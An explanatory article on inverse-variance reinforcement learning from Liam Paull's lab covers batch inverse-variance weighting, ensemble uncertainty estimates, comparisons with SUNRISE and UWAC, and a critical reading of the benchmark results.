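# Liam Paull's research on uncertainty and sample-efficient deep reinforcement learning

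## Why do reinforcement learning agents learn from noisy targets, and what helps when the noise is known?

Liam Paull is a roboticist and associate professor at the Université de Montréal, where he co-leads the Robotics and Embodied AI Lab. He is also a member of Mila, the Montréal AI institute, whose page *Liam Paull* lists modelling uncertainty among the lab's problems. At the 2022 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), Paull and two colleagues from the lab, Vincent Mai and Kaustubh Mani, published a method called inverse-variance reinforcement learning (IV-RL). It aims to improve sample efficiency, which is how well an agent performs for a given amount of interaction with its environment. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty Estimation* (Mai, Mani and Paull, 2022) draws its motivation from robotics, where collecting data is slow and costly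 with a robot arm and even more expensive with a self-driving car.

The method starts from the fact that reinforcement learning agents train on targets that are partly their own guesses, some of which are much worse than others.

### Learning from guesses

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that makes decisions, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state *s* (for a robot, perhaps its joint angles and speeds) and takes an action *a*. The environment returns a numerical reward *r* and a new state *s′*. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A good policy collects a large total of future rewards, where a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^*t*. The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

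The Q-value of an action in a state is the total discounted future reward expected after taking that action. An agent that knew the true Q-values could pick the action with the highest one. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network called the Q-network estimates them. It needs training examples, which are inputs paired with the right answers, or labels. A person can label photographs of animals, but nobody can look up a Q-value, because it depends on everything that happens after the action.

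The usual way out is to build a substitute label, the target:

$$T(s,a) = r + \gamma\,\bar{Q}(s',a')$$

Here *a′* is the action the policy would take in the new state, and Q̄ is the network's current estimate of what that action is worth. The equation would hold on average if the right-hand side used the true Q-values (this is Bellman's equation), but the algorithm uses estimates. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99 and the network estimates that the next state-action pair is worth 50. The target is then 50.5, of which the agent has observed 1 and estimated 49.5. If the next pair is really worth 40, the target is 9.9 too high. Training moves the estimate for *s* towards this target, and that estimate is then used in the targets for the states that lead to *s*.

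Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, noted that the targets in reinforcement learning change during training, unlike the labels in supervised learning, which are fixed from the start. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the network as "chasing its own tail" and warns that this feedback loop can make the estimates grow without bound.

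Two devices make this manageable. The first is a replay buffer, which stores past steps so that each training update can use a small random selection of them, called a mini-batch. Mnih and colleagues used mini-batches of 32 from a memory of a million frames. Random selection breaks up the strong correlation between consecutive steps, and the agent can learn from each step many times. The second device is a target network, a copy of the Q-network that supplies Q̄ and changes more slowly, which keeps the target steadier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) presents both as ways of stabilising training, but neither shows which targets are more reliable.

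Paull's group built on two algorithms of this kind. The first is the deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues applied to seven Atari games. Its network outputs a Q-value for each available action, which suits problems with a short list of discrete actions, and its target uses the next action with the highest estimate. The second, soft actor-critic (SAC), handles continuous actions such as motor torques. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) describes separate networks for the policy (the actor) and the Q-values (the critic), and a bonus for choosing actions more randomly, which encourages exploration. The actor trains on the critic's estimates, so the critic's errors also affect the policy.

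### Where the noise comes from

Mila's *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Via Uncertainty Estimation*, a plain-language companion to the 2022 paper, describes where the noise in a target comes from. The reward, the next state, and the policy's next action may each be random. The estimate Q̄ may also be wrong because the agent has little experience of the situation.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data or the environment and remains however much data one collects, whereas epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more data. Flipping a fair coin many times, for example, does not help predict the next flip. On the podcast TalkRL, the researcher Ian Osband illustrated epistemic uncertainty with a biased coin when one doesn't know which way the bias goes. Flipping that coin helps reveal the bias. For a walking robot, an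 unpredictable gust of wind is a source of aleatoric uncertainty, while a poor estimate for a posture the robot has tried only twice reflects mostly epistemic uncertainty.

Paull's group is most concerned with variation in the amount of noise. Noise whose variance differs from one sample to the next is called heteroscedastic, and the noise in targets is an extreme case. When a step ends the episode, there is no next state, so the target is just the reward and contains no estimate. Another target in the same mini-batch may depend almost entirely on the network's estimate for a state it has barely seen. The ordinary training loss, the squared difference between prediction and target, weights both equally.

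### Weighting labels by their variance

Before applying this idea to reinforcement learning, the group studied an easier problem: supervised regression (predicting a number from an input) in which each noisy label comes with its variance σ². In *Batch Inverse-Variance Weighting*, Mai, Khamies and Paull (2021) examined how a neural network should use these variances.

For linear regression statisticians have long had an answer. The Gauss–Markov theorem covers noise that averages to zero, is uncorrelated between samples and has the same variance everywhere. Under those conditions, ordinary least squares gives the most precise estimates of any linear unbiased method. If the variances differ but are known, one can divide each sample's equation by its own σ. All the noise then has variance 1, the theorem applies again, and least squares on the rescaled data is the same thing as minimising

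$$\sum_k \frac{(y_k - x_k\beta)^2}{\sigma_k^2}$$

on the original data, where β holds the coefficients. Each sample gets a weight of 1/σ².

The proof does not apply to neural networks because they are not linear in their parameters, and Mila acknowledges that optimality is harder to prove for them. One can still try the same weights, but Mai and colleagues identified two ways this goes wrong.

The first problem comes from labels that are almost exact. Inverse-variance weighting gives a label with variance 0.0001 a weight of 10,000, compared with 1 for a label with variance 1. A network learns through small adjustments, each based on one mini-batch, so a single near-exact label can determine almost all of an adjustment. The network may then overfit a few samples.

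The other problem is that the weights change the size of the adjustments, which practitioners set through a learning rate. If every variance halves, every weight doubles, and with a simple optimiser the step doubles too, as if the learning rate had doubled. Adam, the optimiser used in these experiments, cancels a constant factor in the loss, but in reinforcement learning the noise changes as the agent learns, so the factor doesn't stay constant.

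Batch Inverse-Variance weighting (BIV) makes one repair for each problem:

$$L_{\text{BIV}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,\big(f(x_k)-\tilde{y}_k\big)^2}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{\sigma_k^2+\xi}$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the network's prediction, ỹ is the noisy label, and the sums run over one mini-batch. Dividing by the total weight means that only the relative sizes of the weights matter, so the overall noise level does not change the learning rate. The constant ξ (ε in the 2021 paper) caps each weight at 1/ξ. BIV reduces to ordinary mean squared error if all the variances are equal, and nearly does so if ξ is very large.

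To measure how far the weights concentrate on a few samples, Mai and colleagues borrowed a formula from survey statistics. The effective batch size (EBS) is the number of equally weighted samples that a weighted mini-batch is worth:

$$\text{EBS} = \frac{\left(\sum_k w_k\right)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}$$

Take a mini-batch of four labels with variances 1, 4, 9 and 100. The normalised weights come out as follows.

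| | σ² = 1 | σ² = 4 | σ² = 9 | σ² = 100 | EBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ξ = 0 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.01 | about 1.75 |
| ξ = 10 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.04 | about 3.1 |

With ξ = 0, the four labels have an effective sample size of less than two. Setting ξ to 10 gives the two middle labels more influence, while the noisiest label still has little.

Suppose the four labels are independent measurements of one quantity. Their plain average has a variance of about 7.1, which is worse than using the first measurement alone. Pure inverse-variance weights reduce the variance to 0.73, the best possible, while weights with ξ = 10 give about 1.2. So ξ only does harm when the variances are exactly right and the task is this simple. It is useful for training networks, where relying on a single label in each batch works badly, and when the variances themselves are doubtful.

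### Tests with known variances

Mai and colleagues could not find a regression dataset with a variance for each label, so they added noise to two clean ones. UTKFace contains 20,000 photographs of faces labelled with ages from 0 to 116. The Bike Sharing dataset gives hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., along with the date and the weather. For each training label, they drew a variance at random and then drew an error with that variance. They set the average variance high enough to roughly double the test loss of ordinary training. For UTKFace, the average variance was 2,000, which corresponds to a typical error of about 45 years.

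Most of the informative runs drew the noise variances from a gamma distribution, whose shape depends on a parameter α. With the average variance held fixed, a smaller α produces more labels that are nearly exact and a few that are far worse. Lowering α from 1 to 0.25 raises the share of face labels whose noise has a standard deviation below five years from about 1% to about 26%. The table gives each method's lowest test loss, averaged over five runs and measured against clean test labels. "Cutoff" discards every label whose variance exceeds a threshold, and its figures are for the best of the four thresholds reported in each case.

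| Training method | Faces, α = 1 | Faces, α = 0.5 | Faces, α = 0.25 | Bikes, α = 1 | Bikes, α = 0.5 | Bikes, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary squared error | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.122 | 0.116 | 0.119 |
| Plain 1/σ² weights | 0.99 | 1.65 | diverged | 0.120 | 0.554 | diverged |
| Best cutoff | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.111 | 0.097 | 0.085 |
| BIV | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.096 | 0.088 | 0.079 |
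| Clean labels | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.066 | 0.066 | 0.066 |

At α = 0.25, BIV removes about three-quarters of the extra loss caused by the noise on both datasets. Ordinary squared error gains nothing from the extra good labels, and Mai and colleagues found that only the average variance affected its performance. On the faces, plain weights do no better than always guessing the average age, and sometimes much worse. The labels are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, so that guess would give a loss of about 1, compared with 0.99 and 1.65 for plain weights. At α = 0.25, training with plain weights diverged on every seed. When Mai and colleagues added the two repairs back separately, ξ accounted for most of the improvement. Normalisation mattered less, at least with Adam.

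The comparison with the cutoff is closer. On the bike data at α = 0.25, the cutoff's error is 0.085 and BIV's is 0.079, each with a standard deviation of 0.006, so a crude filter provides most of the benefit if its threshold is well chosen. But the best threshold changes with α. On the face data, it fell from the average variance at α = 1 to a twentieth of that average at α = 0.25. BIV used ξ = 0.05 throughout the table, and Mai and colleagues recommend 0.01 to 0.1 for any labels scaled in this way. They arrived at that range using the same two datasets, and reporting the lowest point of each test curve makes every method look somewhat better than it is.

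BIV also helps only when the noise variances differ, and it works best when some are close to zero. The gain shrank when Mai and colleagues drew the variances from a uniform distribution, and it disappeared when the variances were identical, which follows from the formula.

BIV's biggest advantage in these experiments was that the researchers gave it the true variances. When they corrupted those values with errors whose standard deviation was a third of the variance, the errors did little damage. Doubling the disturbance setting sharply reduced the benefit on the bike data and eliminated it on the face data. A reinforcement learning agent isn't given the variances, so IV-RL must estimate them with neural networks. That remains hard even in supervised learning. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) reports "severe practical challenges" in training networks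 to predict a mean and a variance together.

Reinforcement learning also lacks two simplifying conditions of the 2021 set-up. First, the artificial errors averaged to zero, whereas DQN picks the highest of several noisy estimates, which tends to be too high, and weighting by variance does not correct this bias. Second, the noise was unrelated to the input, so every kind of face had some good labels, whereas an agent's worst targets cluster in the states it knows least. Mai and colleagues raised a more general version of this concern: in a region with noisier labels, learning might be harmed by the noise and also slowed by the low weights.

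## How does inverse-variance reinforcement learning estimate and use uncertainty?

To weight a target, r + γQ̄(s′,a′), IV-RL must first estimate the target's noise from how the agent produced it.

### Splitting the variance of a target

If a walking robot repeated the same action *a* from the same state *s*, four things might differ: the reward *r*, the next state *s′*, the next action *a′* and the target network's estimate Q̄(s′,a′).

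In their 2022 paper, Mai and colleagues treat all four as random variables and ask for the variance of the target *T*, given *s* and *a*. If the reward and the estimate are independent, their variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(T) = \mathrm{Var}(r) + \gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar{Q})$$

The last term still mixes the network's errors with the luck of where the robot lands. The law of total variance separates them. Suppose that at each next pair (s′,a′) the estimate has mean *m* and variance *v*. The average of Q̄² at that pair is then *v* + *m*². Averaging this over all the next pairs and subtracting the square of the overall mean leaves E[*v*] + E[*m*²] − E[*m*]², and the last two terms are the variance of *m*. So

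$$\mathrm{Var}(T) = \underbrace{\gamma^2\,\mathrm{E}[v]}_{\text{network}} + \underbrace{\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}(m) + \mathrm{Var}(r)}_{\text{environment and policy}}$$

The first term measures how unreliable the network's estimates are, on average, in the states this step can lead to. The second measures how much the value of the next state depends on chance, and the third measures how random the reward is.

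Suppose the reward is fixed, and calm air and a gust are equally likely. The estimate has mean 50 and variance 4 after calm air, and mean 40 and variance 16 after a gust. The average variance, E[*v*], is then 10, and the variance of the means, Var(*m*), is 25, so with γ = 0.99 the target's variance is about 34.3. The network's uncertainty contributes 9.8 of this, which more experience could reduce, and the wind contributes the other 24.5.

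The independence assumption often fails. For example, a gust can both lower the reward and lead to a worse state, in which case the formula understates the total. This matters little in practice because IV-RL never adds up the three terms.

A second approximation matters more. E[*v*] is an average over next pairs, but each step in the replay buffer contains only one next state, so Mai and colleagues use the variance at the sampled pair instead, assuming it is an unbiased estimate. Even if it is, the weights built from it can introduce a bias. In the example, targets that passed through calm air have a network variance of 4, and targets that passed through a gust have 16. Pure inverse-variance weights count the calm ones four times as heavily, so the network learns an average next value of 48 instead of the correct 45. The agent learns as if familiar outcomes were more likely than they are.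 A larger ξ, the constant that BIV adds to every variance, weakens this effect. Giving all the targets for the same *s* and *a* the same weight would remove it. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) weights by the uncertainty at the current pair, though its purpose is to resist corrupted data.

### Estimating the variances

A sampled ensemble is a set of ordinary networks, five in this work, that train separately from different random starting weights. To help keep the networks different, each step in the replay buffer also has a random mask that determines which of them learn from it. The networks should agree only where all of them have had enough data, so the variance of their outputs serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

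This measure underestimates uncertainty at the start of training, because new networks all output small values that differ little. One remedy, randomised prior functions, pairs each network with a second, randomly initialised network whose weights stay fixed, and adds their outputs. The trained network learns to cancel the fixed network's output where it has data. Elsewhere the random outputs remain, so the ensemble's predictions still differ. IV-DQN includes this remedy, but the published procedure for IV-SAC does not.

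A variance network gives two outputs for each input *x*, a mean μ and a variance σ². It trains by negative log-likelihood, which for a Gaussian distribution amounts to minimising

$$L_{\text{LA}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\left[\frac{(\mu(x_k)-y_k)^2}{\sigma^2(x_k)} + \ln \sigma^2(x_k)\right]$$

over a mini-batch of *K* labels *y*. (LA stands for loss attenuation.) The network can shrink the first part by predicting a large variance, but the logarithm charges it for doing so. If the error is 3, predicting a variance of 1 costs 9, predicting 100 costs about 4.7, and predicting 9, the squared error, costs about 3.2, which is the minimum. Given many different labels for the same input, the best outputs are the mean and variance of those labels.

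The labels in IV-RL are targets, so the variance network learns how much the targets for a given *s* and *a* vary because of random rewards, next states and next actions. Its estimate also includes some of the change in the targets as the policy changes.

A variance ensemble combines several variance networks. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) treats their predictions as an equal mixture of Gaussians, whose variance is

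$$\sigma^2_{\text{mix}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\left(\sigma_l^2+\mu_l^2\right) - \bar{\mu}^2$$

where μ̄ is the average of the *N* means. This is the law of total variance again, with networks in place of next pairs. If five networks predict means of 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13, each with variance 1, the mixture variance is the average predicted variance plus the variance of the means, or 1 + 2 = 3. With γ = 0.99, the target inherits 0.9801 × 3, or about 2.94. (The text beside this formula in the 2022 paper describes the subtracted term as the average of the squared means. That would give 1 and lose the disagreement altogether, but the paper's pseudocode has the correct version.)

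IV-RL uses the mixture variance at (s′,a′) as its estimate of the network's uncertainty there, which differs slightly from the quantity in the derivation. Suppose the next action gives a reward of +10 or −10 with equal probability and ends the episode. A well-trained variance network predicts a mean of 0 and a variance of 100. The true Q-value is 0, so a target that uses the predicted mean contains no network error, but IV-RL treats it as very noisy. Mai and colleagues acknowledge that their uncertainty measures are proxies that sometimes also capture label noise. They see this as a possible advantage, but it is a drawback in this example.

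### The combined loss

IV-RL trains each network on a sum of two losses:

$$L = L_{\text{BIV}} + \lambda L_{\text{LA}}$$

The losses L_BIV and L_LA both compare the predicted mean for (s,a) with the target, but they use different variances. L_BIV is meant to handle network uncertainty, and it uses γ² times the mixture variance from the ensemble of target networks at the next state-action pair. L_LA is meant to handle the randomness of the environment and policy, and it uses the variance that the network in training predicts for (s,a). The constant λ sets the balance between the two losses.

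Mai and colleagues set a minimum effective batch size (EBS) rather than choosing ξ by hand, because the variances change scale during training. For each mini-batch, the algorithm computes the EBS with ξ = 0 and, if it is below the minimum, searches for a larger ξ that raises it to the minimum. For the earlier mini-batch with variances 1, 4, 9 and 100, a minimum of 3 gives ξ ≈ 7.6. If all four variances were 100 times smaller, ξ would be 100 times smaller too and the weights would not change.

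The minimum also limits how much the weights can vary within a batch. The ratio of EBS to batch size equals 1/(1 + *c*²), where *c* is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. A minimum of 50% allows *c* to reach 1, while 95% keeps it below about 0.23. For IV-SAC, Mai and colleagues tried minimums from 50% to 99%. Near 99%, the BIV part is close to ordinary squared error.

SAC's actor normally tries to maximise the average of the critic's estimates over a mini-batch. IV-SAC replaces this with a weighted average:

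$$L_{\text{actor}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\left(\alpha \ln \pi(a_k|s_k) - \mu_{\hat{Q}}(s_k,a_k)\right)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here π is the policy, α sets the strength of SAC's bonus for randomness, and *w* = 1/(σ² + ξ) uses the critic ensemble's variance at the current state-action pair, with a separate ξ. The actor therefore learns most where the critic's estimates have low variance. Mai and colleagues justify this as Bayesian estimation of an expected value, but the argument is loose. Inverse-variance weighting is the best way to combine several measurements of one quantity, but the Q-values of different states are different quantities. The weighted average favours familiar states, so it does not estimate the original average more precisely. The weighting is easier to defend as a practical way to limit the influence of bad estimates on the policy.

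### Two earlier weighting schemes

IV-RL was not the first method to give uncertain targets less weight. Lee, Laskin and colleagues (2020), in *SUNRISE*, took the standard deviation σ of a sampled ensemble at the next pair and used the weight

$$w = \mathrm{sigmoid}(-\sigma\,\tau) + 0.5$$

where τ is an adjustable constant, called the temperature. The sigmoid function squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Since σ cannot be negative, the weight always lies between 0.5 and 1, so the worst target still counts at least half as much as the best. SUNRISE weights only the critic's loss.

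Wu, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method known as UWAC for agents that learn from a fixed dataset and cannot collect more. The danger there is that the policy picks actions absent from the data, for which the Q-estimates can be arbitrary. UWAC runs the network 100 times with random units switched off (Monte Carlo dropout) and takes the variance of the outputs. It weights both the critic and the actor by the inverse variance. In the form Mai and colleagues give, the weight is

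$$w = \min\left(\frac{\beta}{\sigma^2},\ 1.5\right)$$

with β another adjustable constant.

Both formulas depend on the absolute size of the variances. The table shows the weights they give for four variances, and then for the same variances divided by 100. It uses τ = 10 and β = 1.6, which are among the settings Mai and colleagues tried, and a minimum EBS of 3 for BIV. The BIV weights add up to 1, so they can only be compared within a row.

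| Scheme | Variances | Lowest | Second | Third | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUNRISE | 1, 4, 9, 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SUNRISE | 0.01, 0.04, 0.09, 1 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| UWAC | 1, 4, 9, 100 | 1.50 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| UWAC | 0.01, 0.04, 0.09, 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| BIV | 1, 4, 9, 100 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| BIV | 0.01, 0.04, 0.09, 1 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.03 |

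With these settings, SUNRISE gives nearly the same weight to all the larger variances, and UWAC does the same for the smaller ones. One could retune τ or β for either scale, but the scale changes as the agent learns. The exact shape of the weights may matter less than how well they suit the scale of the variances. Wu and colleagues noticed no significant difference when they weighted by standard deviation instead of variance, and dropout performed much like one kind of ensemble on their robotic hand tasks.

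### Objections to the weights

According to the derivation, a target's weight should be one over the sum of its variances, but IV-RL's combined loss adds two weights rather than two variances. In the Mila article, Mai and colleagues concede that they could not add the variances in a single loss because negative log-likelihood already contains its own inverse-variance weights.

Suppose one target has a variance of 1 from the network and 1 from the environment, and another has 1 from the network and 100 from the environment. In theory, their weights should be 1/2 and 1/101, a ratio of about fifty to one. Adding the separate inverse variances (with λ = 1, no ξ and no normalisation) gives 2 and 1.01, or about two to one. IV-RL therefore largely ignores a target only when both variances are high.

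Adding the two estimates would not be right either. Jordahn and colleagues point out that a variance network's σ² absorbs all of the remaining prediction error. It may therefore already include some of the network noise, which the sum would count twice.

According to the Mila article, the predicted variances are also not calibrated, so their scale cannot be trusted. BIV tolerates this if every variance is wrong by the same factor, as the table shows, but not if the factor differs between samples. Mai and colleagues avoid these estimates where the scale matters. For IV-SAC's exploration bonus, which adds a standard deviation to a Q-value, they went back to sampled ensembles.

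A low-variance target can also be wrong. If all five networks predict about 60 for a pair that is worth 40, BIV gives the target a high weight. The networks could plausibly share such an error because they learn from largely the same data with the same algorithm. DQN also picks the highest estimate, which pushes all of their predictions upwards. Lee and colleagues cite double Q-learning, which keeps two independent estimators, as a remedy for this upward bias. Weighting can still help when the overestimates are also uncertain. Wu and colleagues found that Q-values exploded on several offline tasks with their unweighted baseline but stayed at meaningful levels with UWAC.

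The double penalty for noisier regions that Mai and colleagues feared in 2021 can also occur in IV-RL. A rarely visited region tends to have uncertain targets, which get low weights, so the network learns about the region slowly and its estimates there stay uncertain. In IV-SAC, the actor also gives such a region less weight. Certainty can counter this by spreading backwards from the end of an episode. Targets there have no network variance, so they get high weights. Once the network has learned those final values, the targets one step earlier become more reliable, and so on. This order of learning is sensible if the agent reaches the end often enough. The minimum EBS also keeps uncertain targets from losing all their influence.

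### Can the variance network damage the estimate?

A variance network can predict high noise when the model has simply failed to learn the data. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained networks to fit a simple sine wave with very little noise. Networks trained with squared error reached the best fit in 100,000 updates, while those trained with negative log-likelihood still fit poorly after 10 million.

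Seitzer and colleagues explain this by a feedback loop. The network fits part of the curve first and predicts a small variance there. Where it fits badly, it predicts a large variance, which shrinks the corrections to its predicted mean. If the variance matches the squared error, the correction is proportional to one over the error, so the worst-fitted points have the least influence. In a task about predicting the motion of a sliding object, the points the network neglected were the most important, because they captured the physical interactions. Seitzer and colleagues proposed multiplying each sample's loss by σ^(2β), where this β runs from 0 (ordinary negative log-likelihood) to 1 (squared-error training for the mean). They found that 0.5 was generally the best compromise.

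IV-RL has some protection because L_BIV also trains the mean, with weights that do not depend on the variance predicted for the current pair. If the network fits a state badly but the target looks reliable, L_BIV still corrects the prediction. How much this helps depends on λ.

Recent work disagrees about how serious the problem is. In *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025) proved that the unregularised loss has no finite minimum in a continuous idealisation of very flexible networks. If the mean fits a label exactly, the variance can shrink towards zero, and the logarithm of the variance then falls without limit. They showed that both the mean and the variance need a complexity penalty, since penalising only one leaves the loss unbounded. They also observed a sharp transition between fitting everything as signal and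 treating everything as noise. The published formula for L_LA has nothing like ξ to keep the variance away from zero, but IV-RL's targets keep changing, which makes a lasting exact fit less likely.

By contrast, Jordahn and colleagues did not see the damage to the mean in their 2026 experiments. On the face-age data, a model trained with plain negative log-likelihood had an average error of 4.86 years, compared with 4.88 for a model with constant variance. They suspect that earlier studies stopped training too soon because they monitored the likelihood on validation data instead of the error of the mean. They did see predicted variances collapse towards zero, often still in the right order, and had to rescale them using held-out data. BIV would tolerate variances that were all wrong by the same factor, but L_LA does not correct for this, and a reinforcement learning agent has no held-out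 set of true Q-values with which to rescale them.

Learning the variance can even improve the mean. *Halo* (2026) presents evidence of this in time-series forecasting. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) found that the ordinary heteroscedastic loss beat squared error, while a version designed to be more stable could lose accuracy when the data had no noise. So learning the variance can harm the mean, but does not always do so. These are all supervised problems with fixed labels, so they don't show how often the harm occurs when the targets change during training.

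### Uncertainty as a reason to explore

Many exploration methods send an agent towards actions whose value is uncertain, because it can learn the most from them. IV-SAC does this too, by choosing the candidate action with the highest sum of estimated value and uncertainty bonus. It then gives the uncertain experiences it sought out little weight, which seems odd.

In an appendix, Mai and colleagues reply that exploration seeks actions whose Q(s,a) is uncertain, while IV-RL gives less weight to uncertain targets, which the agent obtains after acting. If the robot tries an unfamiliar step and falls, ending the episode, the step's Q-value was uncertain beforehand but the target is just the reward, so the agent explores the step and gives the result a high weight.

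The reply is weaker when an unfamiliar step leads to more unfamiliar states. Mai and colleagues accept that neighbouring states tend to have related uncertainties, partly because the agent meets them on the same trajectory and partly because one network estimates both. They note that the target networks lag behind the Q-networks, which weakens this link, and that raising the minimum EBS gives uncertain targets more influence. They also point out that IV-SAC works with the exploration bonus switched on. This shows that the two can work together but doesn't rule out interference, and Mai and colleagues leave the interaction to future research.

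## What did the experiments show, and how firm are the results?

Mai and colleagues tested IV-RL on eight simulated tasks, three with discrete actions and five with continuous actions. Most results summarise 25 training runs, because runs of the same algorithm can end with very different scores if they start from different random numbers.

The baselines were ordinary DQN or SAC, an ensemble version of the same algorithm without inverse-variance weights, and SUNRISE. The plain ensemble is the most useful baseline for judging the weights, because five networks can beat one even if the agent ignores their disagreement. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) saw this effect in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, where averaging an ensemble's Q-values was a strong competitor on pendulum and locomotion tasks for agents that learn a model of their environment.

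### Discrete actions

In LunarLander, the agent fires thrusters to land a spacecraft on a pad. In Cartpole-Noise, it pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and the environment adds noise to the rewards. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The table gives the median number of episodes to solve each task, with BootstrapDQN as the ensemble baseline.

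| Task | IV-DQN | BootstrapDQN | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 227 | 305 | 26% fewer |
| Cartpole-Noise | 112 | 174 | 36% fewer |
| MountainCar | 163 | 149 | 9% more |

The weights' failure to help on MountainCar is unsurprising. In the standard version, the agent loses one point at every step until the car reaches the top, so it must first get there by exploring. Until then, the replay buffer contains no successful attempts for the weights to emphasise.

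Episode count is a slightly awkward measure of sample efficiency because episodes differ in length. An agent that balances the pole for longer collects more steps per episode, so 36% fewer episodes on Cartpole-Noise may mean a smaller reduction in steps. The median also doesn't show how badly the slowest runs went.

### Continuous actions

In the continuous tasks, the agent controls the joints of a simulated body and earns rewards mainly for moving forward. Hopper has one leg, Walker and HalfCheetah have two, Ant has four, and SlimHumanoid is a simplified human figure. The table gives average scores after 200,000 steps for four of the five tasks. It includes the SUNRISE scores that Lee and colleagues published in 2020, with standard deviations over their ten runs.

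| Task | IV-SAC | SUNRISE, 2022 runs | SUNRISE, original 2020 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 3,009 | 1,423 | 1,237 ± 1,124 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,451 | 4,785 | 4,502 ± 444 |
| SlimHumanoid | 2,023 | 1,383 | 1,927 ± 375 |
| Ant | 1,281 | 1,462 | 1,502 ± 484 |

IV-SAC more than doubled SUNRISE's score on Walker and beat it by 46% on SlimHumanoid and 14% on HalfCheetah. Its gain was small on Hopper, and it scored 12% lower than SUNRISE on Ant.

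The 2020 standard deviations allow a rough check on whether chance could explain these gaps. The check assumes that both methods in the 2022 experiments varied from run to run as much as SUNRISE did in 2020. With 25 runs each, the difference between their averages would then have a standard error of about 0.28 standard deviations. The leads on Walker, HalfCheetah and SlimHumanoid are five to six standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The deficit on Ant is only about 1.3 standard errors, so the two methods may be equally good there.

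On Walker, SUNRISE's mean score of 1,237 has a standard deviation of 1,124, which suggests that some of its agents learned to walk while others hardly did. If so, IV-SAC's large lead may come from failing less often rather than from producing much better walkers.

### Can one compare these scores with other papers?

Mai and colleagues took their continuous tasks from a benchmark designed for model-based methods, which learn to predict what the environment will do next. The benchmark's rewards and rules for ending an episode differ from those of the standard versions in OpenAI Gym, a widely used collection of tasks. Their scores therefore cannot be compared with scores on the Gym versions, even when the tasks have the same names.

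Lee and colleagues used the same benchmark, and the SUNRISE scores they reported on Walker, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant are close to those in the 2022 paper. This is reassuring, because a new method can easily look good when compared with a badly tuned rival.

SlimHumanoid is the exception because its 2020 score comes from a version in which an episode can end early, for example when the robot falls. The 2022 experiments probably used the version without early endings, since their episodes averaged 1,000 steps. Comparing IV-SAC's 2,023 with the 2020 score of 1,927 would therefore wrongly suggest that the gain had almost disappeared.

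On the other tasks, the 2020 results include a model-based method, POPLIN-P, which plans its actions with a learned model. After the same number of steps, POPLIN-P scored 597 on Walker, 4,235 on HalfCheetah and 2,330 on Ant. IV-SAC did much better on Walker and clearly better on HalfCheetah, but scored little more than half as much on Ant. So even when it was new, IV-SAC was not the most sample-efficient method on every task.

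All five continuous tasks are also locomotion tasks from one benchmark. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) tested MBPO, a well-known model-based algorithm, on six Gym tasks and six from the DeepMind Control Suite. Both suites use the same physics engine but differ in physical parameters, rewards and the conditions that end an episode. MBPO matched its published performance on Gym but did much worse on the DeepMind tasks, as did related algorithms. IV-SAC is not model-based and may not have this weakness, but five such similar tasks are too few to rule out something like it.

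The evidence for SUNRISE is broader, as Lee and colleagues also tested it on six DeepMind Control tasks with camera images as input and on 26 Atari games. It beat the algorithm it was built on in 23 of the games, although with only three runs per game. Those results come from using the ensemble, weights and exploration bonus together, so they don't isolate the value of weighting.

### Which parts of the method matter?

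Mai and colleagues ran ablations, which remove or replace one component at a time, to find out which parts of IV-RL were responsible for the gains. In one ablation, SAC with a single variance network instead of an ensemble showed no significant improvement over ordinary SAC.

There are good reasons to expect this. A single network's predictions can't be compared with those of other networks, so it mainly learns how much the targets vary. The physics in these simulators is deterministic, so most of that variation comes from the randomness of SAC's actions and from changes in the policy during training. A single variance network is also subject to the feedback loop that Seitzer and colleagues described.

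IV-SAC differs from SUNRISE both in how it estimates uncertainty and in how it turns the estimate into a weight, so a higher score could come from either. In another ablation, Mai and colleagues therefore ran the weighting formulas of SUNRISE and UWAC on the same variance ensembles as BIV. This is a fairer test of the formulas, but only BIV adapts to the changing scale of the variances, so any advantage it has could come from that adaptation rather than from the inverse-variance weights. Giving the other two formulas a constant that adapts in the same way would separate the two effects.

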